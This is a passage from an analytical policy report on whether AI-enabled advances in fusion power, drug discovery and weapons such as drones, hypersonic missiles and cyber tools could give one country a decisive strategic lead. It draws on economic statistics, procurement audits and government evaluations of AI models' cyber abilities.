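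Chinese companies license many of their new drugs to foreign firms. China's regulator counted more than 150 such deals in 2025, with a combined headline value of over $130 billion. In one of the largest, Pfizer paid 3SBio $1.25 billion upfront for rights to a cancer antibody outside China. The headline values overstate what buyers pay, since most of the money depends on later success. Singh found that several AI drug discovery partnerships worth over $5 billion on paper paid only 2% upfront.

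Investment and licensing in AI drug discovery worldwide reached $46 billion in the first half of 2026, more than in the whole of 2025, according to PYMNTS. Insilico earned about $106 million in those six months, and its partners include the American company Eli Lilly, Takeda and several Chinese firms. In April, WAM's *Emirates Drug Establishment announces first fully AI-discovered, developed drug candidate* (2026) reported that an Insilico team in the United Arab Emirates had found a cancer candidate in about six months, after generating and testing some 90 molecules. Any government would find it hard to keep this method to itself, because one company already sells it on three continents.

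Licensing usually gives both China and the United States access to a drug, but not always at the same time. In 2022 the FDA refused to approve sintilimab, a Chinese cancer drug that Eli Lilly had licensed, largely because the main trial had taken place only in China. Rentosertib's phase 3 trial is also entirely in China. If it succeeds, Chinese patients could have the drug several years before Americans do. That delay would come mostly from the FDA's own requirements, and American doctors could prescribe other drugs in the meantime, perhaps including admilparant.

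## Economic data on what cheap fusion power or better drugs would be worth

Even if the fusion plants work and the drugs pass their trials, the country that owns them may not gain enough to outclass its rivals. In most of the cases below, a rough estimate from official statistics puts the gain at a few months to a year of ordinary economic growth, though a country that controls a vital supply can have influence out of proportion to its sales.

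### The American electricity bill

Americans bought 4,058 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to the US Energy Information Administration's (EIA) *Electric Power Monthly* (2026). The average price was 13.63 cents per kilowatt-hour, according to EIA's *Factors affecting electricity prices*, so the total bill was about $553 billion. Gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of everything a country produces in a year, was $30,762 billion, according to FRED's *Gross Domestic Product (GDP)* (2026). Electricity cost about 1.8% of GDP.

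Fusion could reduce only part of that bill, because customers also pay for power lines and substations. Statista's *Distribution of the average electricity price in the United States in 2022* puts generation at almost 62% of the price. Factory prices, which EIA describes as generally close to wholesale prices, suggest a similar share. They averaged 8.62 cents in 2025, or 63% of the overall average.

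Daily Energy Insider's *EIA report finds electricity price rise linked to delivery, power production costs* gives a lower share of 54% for 2016, down from about 69% a decade earlier. Gas was cheap in 2016 and expensive in 2022, which probably explains much of the difference. But networks are also getting more expensive. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and The Brattle Group (2026) found that investor-owned utilities' inflation-adjusted spending on networks rose between 2019 and 2024, partly because of ageing equipment, while their generation costs fell.

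### If generation cost half as much

If generation made up 62% of the electricity bill in 2025, it cost about $343 billion. Halving that cost would save $171 billion a year, or 0.56% of GDP, about $500 per person. If generation made up only 54% of the bill, the saving would be 0.49% of GDP. Output could rise by roughly the amount saved, because the freed workers, fuel and capital could be used to make other things.

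The gain would be somewhat larger if people used more electricity once it became cheaper. Halving generation costs would cut the average price from 13.63 to about 9.4 cents. If customers then bought so much more electricity that their total spending stayed the same, the gain would be

553 × ln(13.63 / 9.4) = $205 billion

or 0.67% of GDP. Even free generation would save only 1.1% of GDP at present levels of use.

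The US economy grew 2.2% in 2025 and 2.8% in 2024, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Advance Estimate), 4th Quarter and Year 2025* (2026). Halving generation costs would therefore add about as much to output as three months of growth at the 2025 rate. This gain would happen once and would not make the economy grow faster afterwards.

The gain would also take decades to arrive. In the illustrative build-out described earlier, fusion meets less than 8% of present American electricity demand in 2047. If that electricity cost half as much as today's, the saving would be about 0.04% of GDP, roughly the amount the economy grows in a week.

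To halve generation costs, fusion would have to produce electricity for about $42 per megawatt-hour. Killeen's optimistic simulation gives $45 for a mature plant, while the typical figure from Böhnlein and colleagues is $115 for the tenth plant. The investment bank Lazard estimated in June 2025 that new American solar farms cost $38 to $78 per megawatt-hour without subsidies, new gas plants $48 to $109, and new fission plants $141 to $220. Fusion could therefore be much cheaper than fission and still cost more than solar and gas. Some buyers would pay more for fusion power because it would be available at night, when solar farms cannot supply electricity without storage.

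Fusion would have even more trouble competing with existing gas plants, because their owners have already paid for them. EIA's *Electricity Monthly Update* (2026) puts the cost of fuel for a megawatt-hour at about $22 in August 2026, using the price at Henry Hub, the main American gas trading point. At the average gas price for 2025, the fuel would cost about $28. A utility would have little reason to shut such a plant and buy fusion power at $45 unless the government taxed or limited carbon emissions.

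Customers might also have to wait for lower bills. Gas sets the wholesale price during most hours in most regional markets, according to EIA. The first fusion plants would sell at that price, and their owners would keep the difference between that price and their costs. Bills wouldn't fall much until fusion had displaced gas in many of those hours.

### Factories, exports and data centres

Cheap power could attract industries that use a lot of it. Making a tonne of aluminium takes about 14,000 kilowatt-hours, which would cost $1,200 at the average American industrial price, or almost half of what the metal sold for in 2025. Smelters therefore cluster near cheap hydropower and gas. But the world's annual output of primary aluminium sells for roughly $190 billion, equal to 0.6% of American GDP, and most of that pays for materials, power and equipment. American industry as a whole spent $84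 billion on electricity in 2024, according to EIA's *Revenue from Sales of Electricity to Ultimate Customers*, so even halving that bill would save only 0.14% of GDP. The gain depends entirely on price, since companies have no reason to move a smelter for fusion power that costs more than Canadian hydropower.

Selling fusion plants abroad could bring in more. A country that exported 20 gigawatts of plants a year at about $6,000 per kilowatt would receive $120 billion in annual revenue, or 0.4% of American GDP. That price is the average Böhnlein and colleagues found in cost studies for a tenth plant. But 20 gigawatts is more than the United States builds in any year up to 2047 in the earlier example. Some buyers might pay extra to avoid importing fuel, but most would compare the price with that of Chinese solar panels and batteries.

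Data centres depend less on the price of power. Nvidia's chief executive said in 2025 that a one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $50 billion to $60 billion. Spread over five years, $50 billion is $10 billion a year, while electricity at the average industrial price would cost about $750 million a year. Halving the price of power would cut the combined annual cost by about 3.5%. An owner with expensive chips and no grid connection would pay well above the normal price to get power sooner.

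Fusion is unlikely to be the quickest way to provide it. The EIA expects American solar capacity to rise from 123 gigawatts in 2024 to 223 gigawatts in 2027. Allowing for nights and clouds, the added panels would produce more than half as much electricity as the 2047 fusion fleet in the earlier example.

### Sales of new drugs

The world spent about $1.7 trillion on medicines in 2024 before discounts, according to the data company IQVIA. That was about 1.5% of world output. North America accounted for 53% of sales in 2023 and Europe for 23%, according to EFPIA, the European industry's trade body. China's share was roughly a tenth. American companies earn about half of the revenue of the world's 20 largest drug makers.

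Suppose AI gives one country new medicines with sales of $340 billion a year, a fifth of the present world market. If that country were the United States, its own patients would buy about half, leaving $170 billion from abroad, or 0.55% of GDP. China would earn about $306 billion from abroad, or 1.6% of its GDP, because its own patients would buy a much smaller share. Both estimates are generous because they treat revenue as profit and assume that the new drugs take no sales from the country's older ones.

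Denmark shows how much a few drugs can do for a small economy. The Danish company Novo Nordisk sells the weight-loss drug Wegovy and the diabetes drug Ozempic, mostly abroad. According to the first official estimates, the Danish economy would hardly have grown in 2023 without its pharmaceutical industry. But Novo's lead in weight-loss drugs lasted only 29 months, from the FDA's approval of Wegovy in June 2021 to its approval of Eli Lilly's rival drug, Zepbound, in November 2023. Novo's patents did not block Zepbound because Lilly used a different molecule, which also caused greater weight loss. In September 2025 Novo announced 9,000 job cuts.

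### Longer and healthier lives

Economists usually estimate the value of better health from how much money people accept in exchange for risk, rather than from drug sales, which are a poor measure of it. If workers want an extra $1,000 a year for a job that adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, 10,000 of them together receive an extra $10 million for one expected death. Economists call that $10 million the value of a statistical life.

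Using this approach, Kevin Murphy and Robert Topel estimated in 2006 that a cure for cancer would be worth about $50 trillion to present and future Americans, several times annual US GDP at the time. Andrew Scott and colleagues calculated in *Nature Aging* in 2021 that slowing ageing enough to add one year to life expectancy would be worth $38 trillion.

These sums describe how much people value being alive. Most of this value adds nothing to a government's power, because it cannot tax an extra year of healthy retirement or spend it on ships. The part that does add to its power comes from work and from lower medical costs. If people used their better health to retire later, and worked 41 years instead of 40, the workforce would grow by 2.5% and output by perhaps 1.5% to 2.5%, but this would take decades.

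Lower medical costs could matter sooner. The United States spent $5.3 trillion on health care in 2024, or 18% of GDP. Drugs that cut this by a tenth would save 1.8% of GDP, three times the saving from halving electricity generation costs. Few medicines have reduced total spending that way, because the drugs themselves cost money and patients who survive one disease later need treatment for others.

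### How much the inventor keeps

Most of the value of an invention goes to the people who use it. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators kept about 2.2% of the total value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. He compared companies' profits above a normal return on their capital with the savings from rising productivity. Competitors soon copied most innovations, and prices fell.

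Drug makers probably keep more, because they have patents. Tomas Philipson and Anupam Jena estimated in 2006 that the companies behind HIV drugs kept about 5% of the drugs' value, and that patients received nearly all the rest by living longer.

A patent usually lasts 20 years from filing, but trials use up many of those years, and rivals can learn from the patent how to make the drug. When it expires, other companies sell copies. The FDA found that with six or more generic competitors, the price falls by over 95%. A government can also allow copies before the patent expires. In 2012 India let a local company copy Bayer's patented cancer drug Nexavar, and the price fell by 97%.

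Price controls pass more of the gain to buyers. RAND found that, before discounts, American prices for brand-name drugs in 2022 were more than four times those in 33 other, mostly rich, countries. China cut the prices of drugs it added to its public insurance list in 2024 by an average of 63%. American patients therefore pay for a large share of the industry's profits, wherever the company is based. Licensing spreads the gains further by giving a foreign company the right to make and sell a drug in return for fees.

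A fusion company would have even less freedom to set its price than a drug company, because electricity buyers can usually choose gas or solar, while a cancer patient may have no other treatment.

### When rivals gain too

To get a decisive lead, a country must pull further ahead of its rivals (a relative gain), not just become richer than it was before (an absolute gain).

Suppose an invention is worth 1% of world income and benefits every country in proportion to its income. Also suppose the inventing country has a quarter of world income, and its companies keep 5% of the invention's total value.

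| Choice | Gain to inventing country | Gain to everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Sell it worldwide | 1.15% of income | 0.95% of income |
| Keep it at home | 1% of income | None |

Selling the invention worldwide puts the inventing country ahead by only 0.2 percentage points. Keeping it at home increases that lead to one point, but the country gives up 13% of its own benefit. It also gives foreigners a strong incentive to develop a substitute.

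Fusion might help a rival more than the country that invented it. China uses about four times as much electricity as the United States for each dollar of GDP at market exchange rates. If fusion cut the cost of a kilowatt-hour by one cent in both countries, China would save about four times as much as the United States as a share of GDP.

Fusion would also change the value of what countries already own. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the same of major innovations in general, citing railways, which benefited countries rich in the materials for steel. Cheap fusion, by contrast, would hurt gas exporters. The United States exports more liquefied natural gas than any other country, while China is the largest importer of natural gas. Unless the United States kept the technology to itself, fusion could reduce both its advantage as a gas exporter and China's dependence on imported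 gas.

### Withholding energy and medicine

A country that refuses to sell an essential good can do damage far out of proportion to the good's price. Russia supplied about 45% of the European Union's gas imports in 2021 and cut off most of its pipeline deliveries during 2022. That August, European gas prices briefly passed €300 per megawatt-hour, more than ten times their usual level before the crisis. Governments spent hundreds of billions of euros protecting households and companies, but they also found other suppliers and kept sending weapons to Ukraine.

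A fusion exporter could pressure its customers by withholding parts. ARC's early design needs a new inner vessel every year or two, so a foreign owner might have to shut down soon after deliveries stopped. A careful buyer would store spare vessels or keep some gas plants ready, which would add to the cost of fusion.

The Covid-19 pandemic provides the best evidence on medicines. In March 2021 Italy blocked a shipment of 250,000 vaccine doses to Australia. The Serum Institute of India was supposed to be a main supplier to COVAX, the international programme for sharing vaccines, but India largely stopped exporting vaccines that spring when infections surged there, and resumed only in November. COVAX had planned to deliver two billion doses in 2021 but delivered less than half of that. Oliver Watson and colleagues estimated in *The Lancet Infectious Diseases* in 2022 that vaccines prevented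 almost 20 million deaths in their first year, so these delays mattered a great deal to the countries that had to wait.

World output fell by about 3% in 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic. In a worse pandemic, a country with the only vaccine could reopen its factories and protect its soldiers months before its rivals. That head start is probably the most plausible way for a medicine to bring a large relative gain. However, no great power had a vaccine monopoly in 2020, as China, Russia and the West all had vaccines in use by the end of the year.

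The West had better Covid vaccines than China. Britain authorised the first mRNA vaccine, from Pfizer and BioNTech, in December 2020, and China did not authorise one of its own until March 2023. The Chinese government could have bought the foreign vaccine but never approved it for general use on the mainland. The West's lead of more than two years gave it no obvious power over China.

Attempts to trade vaccines for political favours also had limited success. In March 2021 Paraguay's foreign ministry said that intermediaries offering Chinese vaccines had asked it to break relations with Taiwan. China denied any such condition. Paraguay obtained doses elsewhere, including from India, and still recognises Taiwan.

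Old medicines may give a country more leverage than new ones. India makes nearly half of the generic drugs that Americans take, and buys about 70% of its active ingredients from China. China also dominates the production of the chemicals used to make many common antibiotics. If it stopped selling them, hospitals could run short of drugs within months, while new factories would take years to build. But China gained this position through decades of low-cost manufacturing, and making better discoveries with AI would not automatically give a country the same position.

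The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which the US Congress created, warned in April 2025 that China was quickly becoming dominant in biotechnology and that the United States had about three years to act or might never recover. It expected a breakthrough in biotechnology like the arrival of ChatGPT and argued that the United States would be unable to catch up if China got there first. It asked Congress for at least $15 billion over five years.

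The commission is right that research, factories and trained workers can reinforce each other, so a country that loses all three may struggle to rebuild. Its claim about a single breakthrough is harder to accept, because Lilly caught up with Novo in less than three years and Chinese companies sell many of their best new drugs to American firms. A war would stop much of that trade, and losing cheap antibiotics would then probably hurt the United States more than losing a new cancer drug.

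### Comparison with growth and defence

The next table compares the main estimates with American GDP and with growth at the 2025 rate of 2.2%.

| Item | Per year | Share of GDP | Equivalent growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation costs halve | $171 billion | 0.56% | 3 months |
| Generation becomes free | $343 billion | 1.1% | 6 months |
| Exports of 20 GW of fusion plants | $120 billion | 0.4% | 2 months |
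| Foreign sales from a wave of new drugs | $170 billion | 0.55% | 3 months |
| Health care costs fall by a tenth | $530 billion | 1.8% | 10 months |
| US military spending in 2024 | $997 billion | 3.4% | 19 months |

These gains are small compared with the growth that Forethought thinks could follow if AI automated the whole economy, but they look larger compared with defence budgets. Halving generation costs would save more than the United States spent on military research, development and testing in 2025, which Pruet and colleagues put at about $140 billion. It would also save more than half of the $314 billion that the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates China spent on its armed forces in 2024.

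But most of the money would go to households and companies. The federal government collects about 17% of GDP in revenue, so it might receive $29 billion of the $171 billion. If it spent all of that on defence, the military budget would rise by 3%.

National accounts also miss much of the value of entirely new products. They record what people pay, so a cheap cure for a deadly infection adds very little to GDP. Nathan Rothschild, one of the richest men in the world, died of an infected abscess in 1836 because there were no antibiotics to buy. Similarly, someone who added up spending on gaslight and steam engines in 1890 would have learned little about the future of electricity.

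This is a bigger problem for estimates of the value of drugs than of fusion, since a fusion plant produces the same electricity as any other power station. But if power became several times cheaper, people might find uses for it that current spending on electricity doesn't reflect, such as making fuel from air and water on a large scale.

Military uses are another exception. A fusion reactor small enough for a ship could be worth far more to a navy than the electricity it produced, as fission reactors were in submarines. Lockheed Martin announced in 2014 that it hoped to have a compact reactor ready for use within ten years, but it has not produced one.

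## Combat use, tests and procurement records of advanced weapons

Armed forces and their auditors record what weapons did in combat, how they performed in tests and how long they took to build. These records are more useful than economic estimates, because it is hard to put a price on a weapon that wins a war. They suggest that software can change in weeks, while flight tests, factories and training still take years. Cyber weapons go from discovery to use fastest because they are almost entirely software.

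| Weapon | What AI speeds up | What AI hardly speeds up | In service in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous drones | Software, navigation, target recognition, coordination | Making motors and batteries, training crews | Millions of drones in Ukraine, most with a human pilot |
| Hypersonic missiles | Airflow calculations, flight software, choice of targets | Flight tests, factory work | Chinese and Russian missiles, one American battery |
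| Missile defence and lasers | Tracking, sorting real threats from decoys, assigning interceptors | Building radars and interceptors | Conventional interceptors, a few lasers against drones and rockets |
| Cyber weapons | Finding flaws, writing code, running many operations at once | Reaching isolated networks, learning how a target works | Secret state tools, plus AI models that companies sell or give away |

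### Drones in Ukraine

Most of the drones in Ukraine are small, cost a few hundred dollars and have a human pilot, who steers by video over a radio link. By early 2025 drones accounted for 60–70% of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment, according to researchers at RUSI, a British defence institute. Jamming can cut the radio link, often just before the drone reaches its target. AI software that recognises the target can then finish the attack without the pilot. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS, a Washington think tank, reported in 2025 that such software raised the share of attacks that hit from 10–20% to 70–80%. No controlled trial supports those figures, but even half that improvement would more than double the share that hit.

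Drones that coordinate with each other are rarer. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that Ukrainian units had used software from the company Swarmer more than 100 times to let drones divide an attack among themselves. The units usually flew three drones at a time, far fewer than the thousands in some forecasts.

New weapons quickly lose their advantage in the war in Ukraine. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute told a congressional subcommittee in 2024 that Excalibur, a satellite-guided artillery shell, hit its target 70% of the time when Ukraine first used it. Six weeks later, Russian jamming had cut the rate to 6%. Drone makers on both sides therefore change their control software and radio settings every few weeks. Russia also found a way around jamming without AI. From late 2024 it made wide use of drones that pilots steer through a fibre-optic cable, and Ukraine was mass-producing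 its own within months.

How much a drone achieves depends heavily on the opponent. In 2020 Azerbaijan used imported Turkish TB2 drones and Israeli attack drones to destroy much of Armenia's armour and air defence in Nagorno-Karabakh. Armenia was not ready for them, and Azerbaijan won the war in 44 days. Ukraine also had success with the TB2 in the first weeks of the Russian invasion, but largely stopped using it for strikes once Russia had organised its air defences.

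A surprise attack can also take longer to prepare than new software takes to develop. In June 2025, after 18 months of preparation, Ukraine attacked bombers at several Russian airfields with 117 drones it had smuggled into the country in trucks. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated about 20, and Russia continued the war.

### Hypersonic missiles

Hypersonic missiles fly at more than five times the speed of sound and can manoeuvre on the way, which makes them hard to intercept. AI can speed up the heat and airflow calculations used to design them. But no wind tunnel reproduces a whole flight at that speed, so engineers still have to launch missiles to test them.

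The US Army announced in November 2026 that its first battery of Dark Eagle hypersonic missiles was ready for use, three years later than planned, according to UA.News' *US Army says first Dark Eagle hypersonic battery is ready*. The battery has four launchers and eight missiles. In March, the Pentagon's testing office said it would not have enough data until early 2027 to judge how well Dark Eagle would perform in combat, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Test Office Needs More Data On New Hypersonic Missile* (2026). The office also did not know whether Dark Eagle could withstand a cyberattack.

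Failed tests and problems with the launcher caused much of the delay, and the main obstacle now is production. The Army and Navy share the missile, and its manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, can make only six or seven a year, about half the planned rate of 12, according to DefenseScoop (2026). The Maritime Executive's *GAO Audit Digs Up Delays and Overruns in Navy's Hypersonic Missile Program* lists reasons including trouble applying the outer coating, overcomplicated work instructions, incomplete kits of parts and high staff turnover. AI could probably simplify the instructions and track the parts, but it would be less help in replacing experienced workers who leave.

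At the present rate, making the 24 missiles for the Army's three planned batteries would take almost four years, even if the Navy received none. A stock of 500 would take more than 70 years, or about 40 at the planned rate. The Navy is also two years behind in fitting three destroyers to carry the missile, according to *DOD Needs Comprehensive Strategy to Field Hypersonic Missile Capability* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that the first flight tests from one of those ships have slipped from 2025 to 2027.

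The US Air Force is developing a smaller hypersonic missile called HACM. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that the programme had cut its planned flight tests from seven to five and had almost no time to spare. One serious failure would probably prevent it from finishing all five within its five-year limit. Software accounts for less than 5% of the programme's cost, so eliminating that cost would save little money. Faster software development might shorten the schedule, though, because the contractor has missed its software targets and shares a small pool of programmers with other projects.

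China put its DF-17 hypersonic missile into service in 2020, according to a Pentagon report cited in Gândul's Romanian article *Armata SUA a activat prima baterie de rachete hipersonice Dark Eagle*. China therefore had a ground-launched missile of this type about six years before the United States did. This lead hasn't given China an obvious decisive advantage, partly because the United States could respond with submarines, aircraft and other missiles. This supports Aschenbrenner's point that a country can make up for falling behind on one technology.

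New software can greatly improve missiles that a country already has in large numbers. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that Ukraine's interception rate against Russian ballistic missiles fell from 37% in August to 6% in September. Russia had apparently changed how the missiles manoeuvre just before impact, which did not require building a new type of missile. Two months of data cannot rule out other causes, such as a shortage of Ukrainian interceptors.

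### Missile defence and lasers

To stop a missile, a defender has to detect it, predict its path, distinguish it from decoys and assign an interceptor, all within minutes. AI can speed up these steps, but it cannot help a battery that has run out of interceptors. During the 12-day war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, American forces fired more than 100 THAAD interceptors, according to press reports. Lockheed Martin could then produce 96 a year. In January 2026 the company agreed to raise its annual capacity to 400 over seven years.

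New sensors and interceptors are also slow to arrive. In 2019, the US Army chose a company to build a replacement for the Patriot system's radar. GAO reports that the new radar should first be ready for use in the summer of 2027, though two are already in Guam. The Army also wants to replace the Stinger, a short-range anti-aircraft missile, but none of the critical technologies for its successor is fully mature. The programme's experts found some of them less advanced than the contractors had claimed.

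Directed-energy weapons, mostly lasers, could ease the shortage of interceptors because each shot costs only a few dollars. In December 2025, Israel's armed forces received Iron Beam, a laser that destroys rockets, mortar shells and drones. The United States has lasers on a few ships and vehicles, and Britain plans to put one on a destroyer in 2027. These weapons reach only a few kilometres, must keep the beam on one target for several seconds, and work poorly in cloud, fog or dust. AI can help keep the beam on a moving target but cannot stop bad weather from weakening it.

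None of these lasers could stop a long-range nuclear missile. The United States hopes to do that with Golden Dome, a planned system that would include interceptors in space. President Trump said in May 2025 that it would cost $175 billion and be working in about three years. No space-based interceptor is in service yet.

### Why software takes weeks and weapons take years

GAO's assessment covers 104 of the Pentagon's most expensive weapon programmes, which will cost a combined $2.4 trillion or more. It measures how long the major ones take from their official start until some units have the weapon and can operate and maintain it. The average is just over 12 years, which the headline of Military Times' *Pentagon’s top new weapons programs are 12 years behind schedule* (2026) wrongly gives as the delay. The 43 programmes that had already reached the point where units could use the weapon took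 11 years on average. Another 17 that had not reached it were expected to take more than 12. The true average is probably higher, because GAO left out six programmes that still have no new dates, most of them after long delays.

| Change | Approximate time |
|---|---|
| New drone software in Ukraine | A few weeks |
| Existing navy missiles on new army launchers | Under 3 years |
| First Dark Eagle battery | 7 years |
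| Average major American programme | 11 to 12 years |

Part of the difference arises because the few weeks cover one change to an existing drone, while GAO's 11 or 12 years cover the whole development of a new weapon. A fairer comparison is the time Ukraine needed after the 2022 invasion to reach an output of about two million drones a year. That took about two years, still far less than GAO's figure.

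Failure is also far cheaper for a drone maker. At $500 a drone, a Ukrainian team could lose about 80,000 for the price of one missile like Dark Eagle, which the Congressional Budget Office put at $41 million in 2023. Ukrainian pilots find out the same day whether a change worked, while an American test team may wait months for its next launch. The Air Force's new nuclear cruise missile was recently delayed by four months, largely because the old aircraft that support its tests were often out of service.

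Ukrainian units choose much of their own equipment. They earn points for confirmed hits and spend the points on drones in an online catalogue, so makers of poor drones soon lose their customers. The Pentagon, by contrast, usually fixes its requirements years in advance. For example, GAO reports that the US Army spent seven years developing augmented-reality headsets and made almost 10,000 of them. Soldiers found them uncomfortable and no better than their existing equipment, so the headsets will stay in storage.

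The Pentagon's faster procurement route is meant to take no more than five years, but 18 of the 40 programmes that entered it between 2018 and 2025 did so with immature technology. "This is why we are not seeing capabilities fielded any faster," GAO's Shelby Oakley said in the Military Times article. The armed forces began another round of reforms in 2025. In December 2026, GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* found that their plans only partly followed the methods of companies that develop products quickly, in part because the services were reluctant to give their managers enough authority.

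Much of the 12 years therefore comes from how the Pentagon works, and a government that was frightened enough could shorten it without help from AI. It could also build on weapons it already has, as the Army did with navy missiles. The Army fielded its first launchers for them in September 2023, less than three years after hiring a contractor.

A weapon that could settle a war between great powers would usually take years to field, because a country would need large amounts of new hardware and troops trained to use it. It takes weeks when AI improves something the country already owns in quantity, as with Russia's missiles, or when the weapon is software.

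The main gap in this evidence is secret programmes, which GAO's figures exclude although they account for a substantial part of military spending. Some have moved much faster than the average. The F-117, the first stealth attack aircraft, entered service in 1983, five years after the go-ahead, and the US Air Force did not admit its existence until 1988. The first rival stealth aircraft, China's J-20, entered service around 2017. The United States therefore had stealth aircraft to itself for about 34 years, far longer than the exclusive periods for the atomic bomb, ammonia or penicillin. Stealth aircraft helped it defeat Iraq in 1991 but did not let it dictate terms to Russia or China, which both had nuclear weapons.

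### Production in the United States and China

China has far more factories than the United States that it could turn to war production. It accounts for a little under 30% of world manufacturing, and the United States for about 17%. The gap is wider for small drones. US Army Secretary Dan Driscoll told Reuters in November 2025 that the Army was buying about 50,000 drones a year and wanted at least a million within two to three years. He estimated that Ukraine and Russia were each making about four million a year and thought China could probably make more than twice as many.

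A lead in AI might not make up for such a gap. Suppose an American drone with better AI hits its target 75% of the time and a Chinese drone without it hits 15% of the time, which is roughly the improvement Bondar reported.

| Case | Drones a year | Share that hit | Hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2025 purchases | 50,000 | 75% | 37,500 |
| United States, Army's goal | 1,000,000 | 75% | 750,000 |
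| China, estimated capacity | 8,000,000 | 15% | 1,200,000 |

China would have the advantage in both cases. The comparison exaggerates this, since China isn't making eight million military drones a year, and small drones cannot fly across the Taiwan Strait unaided. But China could also catch up by improving its software, which takes much less time than building a drone industry.

American drone makers depend partly on Chinese components. When China sanctioned the American company Skydio in October 2024, Skydio had to ration batteries to its customers.

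Shipbuilding is just as uneven. US Navy intelligence estimated in 2023 that Chinese shipyards had more than 200 times the capacity of American ones. Most of that capacity builds merchant ships, but workers and docks can move between merchant and naval work. The latest American destroyers are up to 55 months behind schedule, according to Military Times.

Nobody outside China knows how many DF-17 missiles it makes each year. CNN reported in November 2025 that satellite images showed expansion since 2020 at more than 60% of 136 sites linked to Chinese missile production or missile forces. This expansion suggests ambition but is weak evidence of output or quality. Chinese missiles and drones have also seen little combat against a strong opponent, so American planners may be overestimating or underestimating them.

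The United States still leads in some complex weapons. Lockheed Martin delivered 191 F-35 stealth fighters in 2025, many of them to allies, while China builds 100 to 120 J-20s a year, by Western estimates. Lockheed's difficulties with the Dark Eagle hypersonic missile show that it cannot easily repeat this with a new product. The Army is now looking for cheaper hypersonic missiles to add to its stock, according to El Cronista's *United States completes deployment of its new hypersonic missile*.

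If AI produced a design for a much better drone or warship tomorrow, China might be the first to field it in large numbers, even if the United States had invented it.

### Cyber weapons

Companies and governments have tested AI's ability to carry out cyberattacks more openly than most of its other military uses.

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tests models on short tasks and on simulated networks, where a model must carry out a whole attack by itself. One of the simulated attacks would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in ability AISI had seen, according to its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one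 of the simulated attacks from start to finish.

These results show that a model can keep a long attack going without human help. But the simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the results are weaker evidence of how a model would do against a well-guarded military system.

In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyber ability, the highest in its safety framework. The 2025 version of that framework applies this level to models that could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. In February 2026, OpenAI had treated GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model at the level below, "High", as a precaution. OpenAI set these thresholds and rated the models itself. It limits Astra's full cyber abilities to a small group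 of testers, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

Cyberattacks have done less in war than many people expected. About an hour before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Russian hackers disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems that Ukrainian forces and civilians used. Ukraine had other ways to communicate, and Starlink terminals began to arrive within days. A cyber "wonder weapon" would have to deliver this kind of opening strike on a much larger scale.

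The political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer studied five Russian operations against Ukraine and argued in *International Security* in 2021 that attackers have to trade speed, intensity and control against one another. A fast attack tends to do little damage or to spread in unintended ways, while a precise and powerful one takes a long time to prepare. AI could weaken this trade-off by doing months of preparation in days, but it would still have to learn how a particular power grid or command system works, and some of that information may not be on any network it can reach.

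Defenders can also repair flaws, which stops attacks that rely on them, but repairs take time to spread. In June 2017, Russia's NotPetya attack caused about $10 billion of damage worldwide, partly through a flaw that Microsoft had fixed in March. Power stations and hospitals often run old software that is hard to update, so an attacker with better AI might find flaws there faster than anyone could repair them.

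Defenders can use the same models to find flaws before attackers do. The time they have depends on how soon attackers get equally good AI. AISI measured that delay by comparing the best closed models, which companies keep on their own computers, with open models, whose safeguards users can remove.

| Open model | Test | Comparable closed model |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Released 4 months earlier |
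| GLM-5.2 | Simulated network | Released almost 7 months earlier |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Released 5 months earlier |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Simulated network | Worse than a model released 7 months earlier |

AISI concludes that the leading open models are 4 to 7 months behind, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. It considers the network results weaker evidence because it has fewer of those tests. The open models were also cheaper to run. One long attempt at a simulated attack cost about $85 with the closed models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and just over $1 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though it did not get as far.

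The lag may have grown again since then. AISI warns that its figures do not predict whether open models will match the large jump of April 2026. A later test by AISI and its American counterpart found that Kimi K3, a newer open model, was better than GLM-5.2 but well behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Chinese companies made all three open models, so the lag is also a rough measure of how far behind China's public models are. Its government may have better models that outsiders have not tested.

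Even a lag of 4 to 7 months might be long enough for a cyberattack. If the American government had private access to a model three months before its release, and open models caught up seven months after release, the United States would have ten months to use its advantage. A rival's defenders would be weakest during those months because they would have no AI as good as the attacker's. Once open models catch up, the rival can use them for defence, but criminals and other states can also use them to attack.

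It is much less certain whether an attack in that period could disable a rival's nuclear forces, because the most important systems are isolated and secret. Published tests cover neither those systems nor the tools that intelligence agencies have built for themselves.

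## Models and wargames on whether new weapons could defeat nuclear deterrence

No country has tried to destroy all of another's nuclear weapons, so there are no combat records to show whether AI would make this possible. The evidence comes instead from physics, arithmetic, arguments among strategists, and exercises in which officials and analysts act out a crisis.

### The retaliation condition

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) examines the argument that the United States should race to build superintelligence. That argument assumes superintelligence would bring a decisive military lead. They point out that no lead over a nuclear power is decisive while that power can still credibly threaten to retaliate. The United States might win an all-out war with China, for example, but it would not risk losing a major city to do so. The lead would also have to come suddenly, because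 rivals could match or interrupt a slow one.

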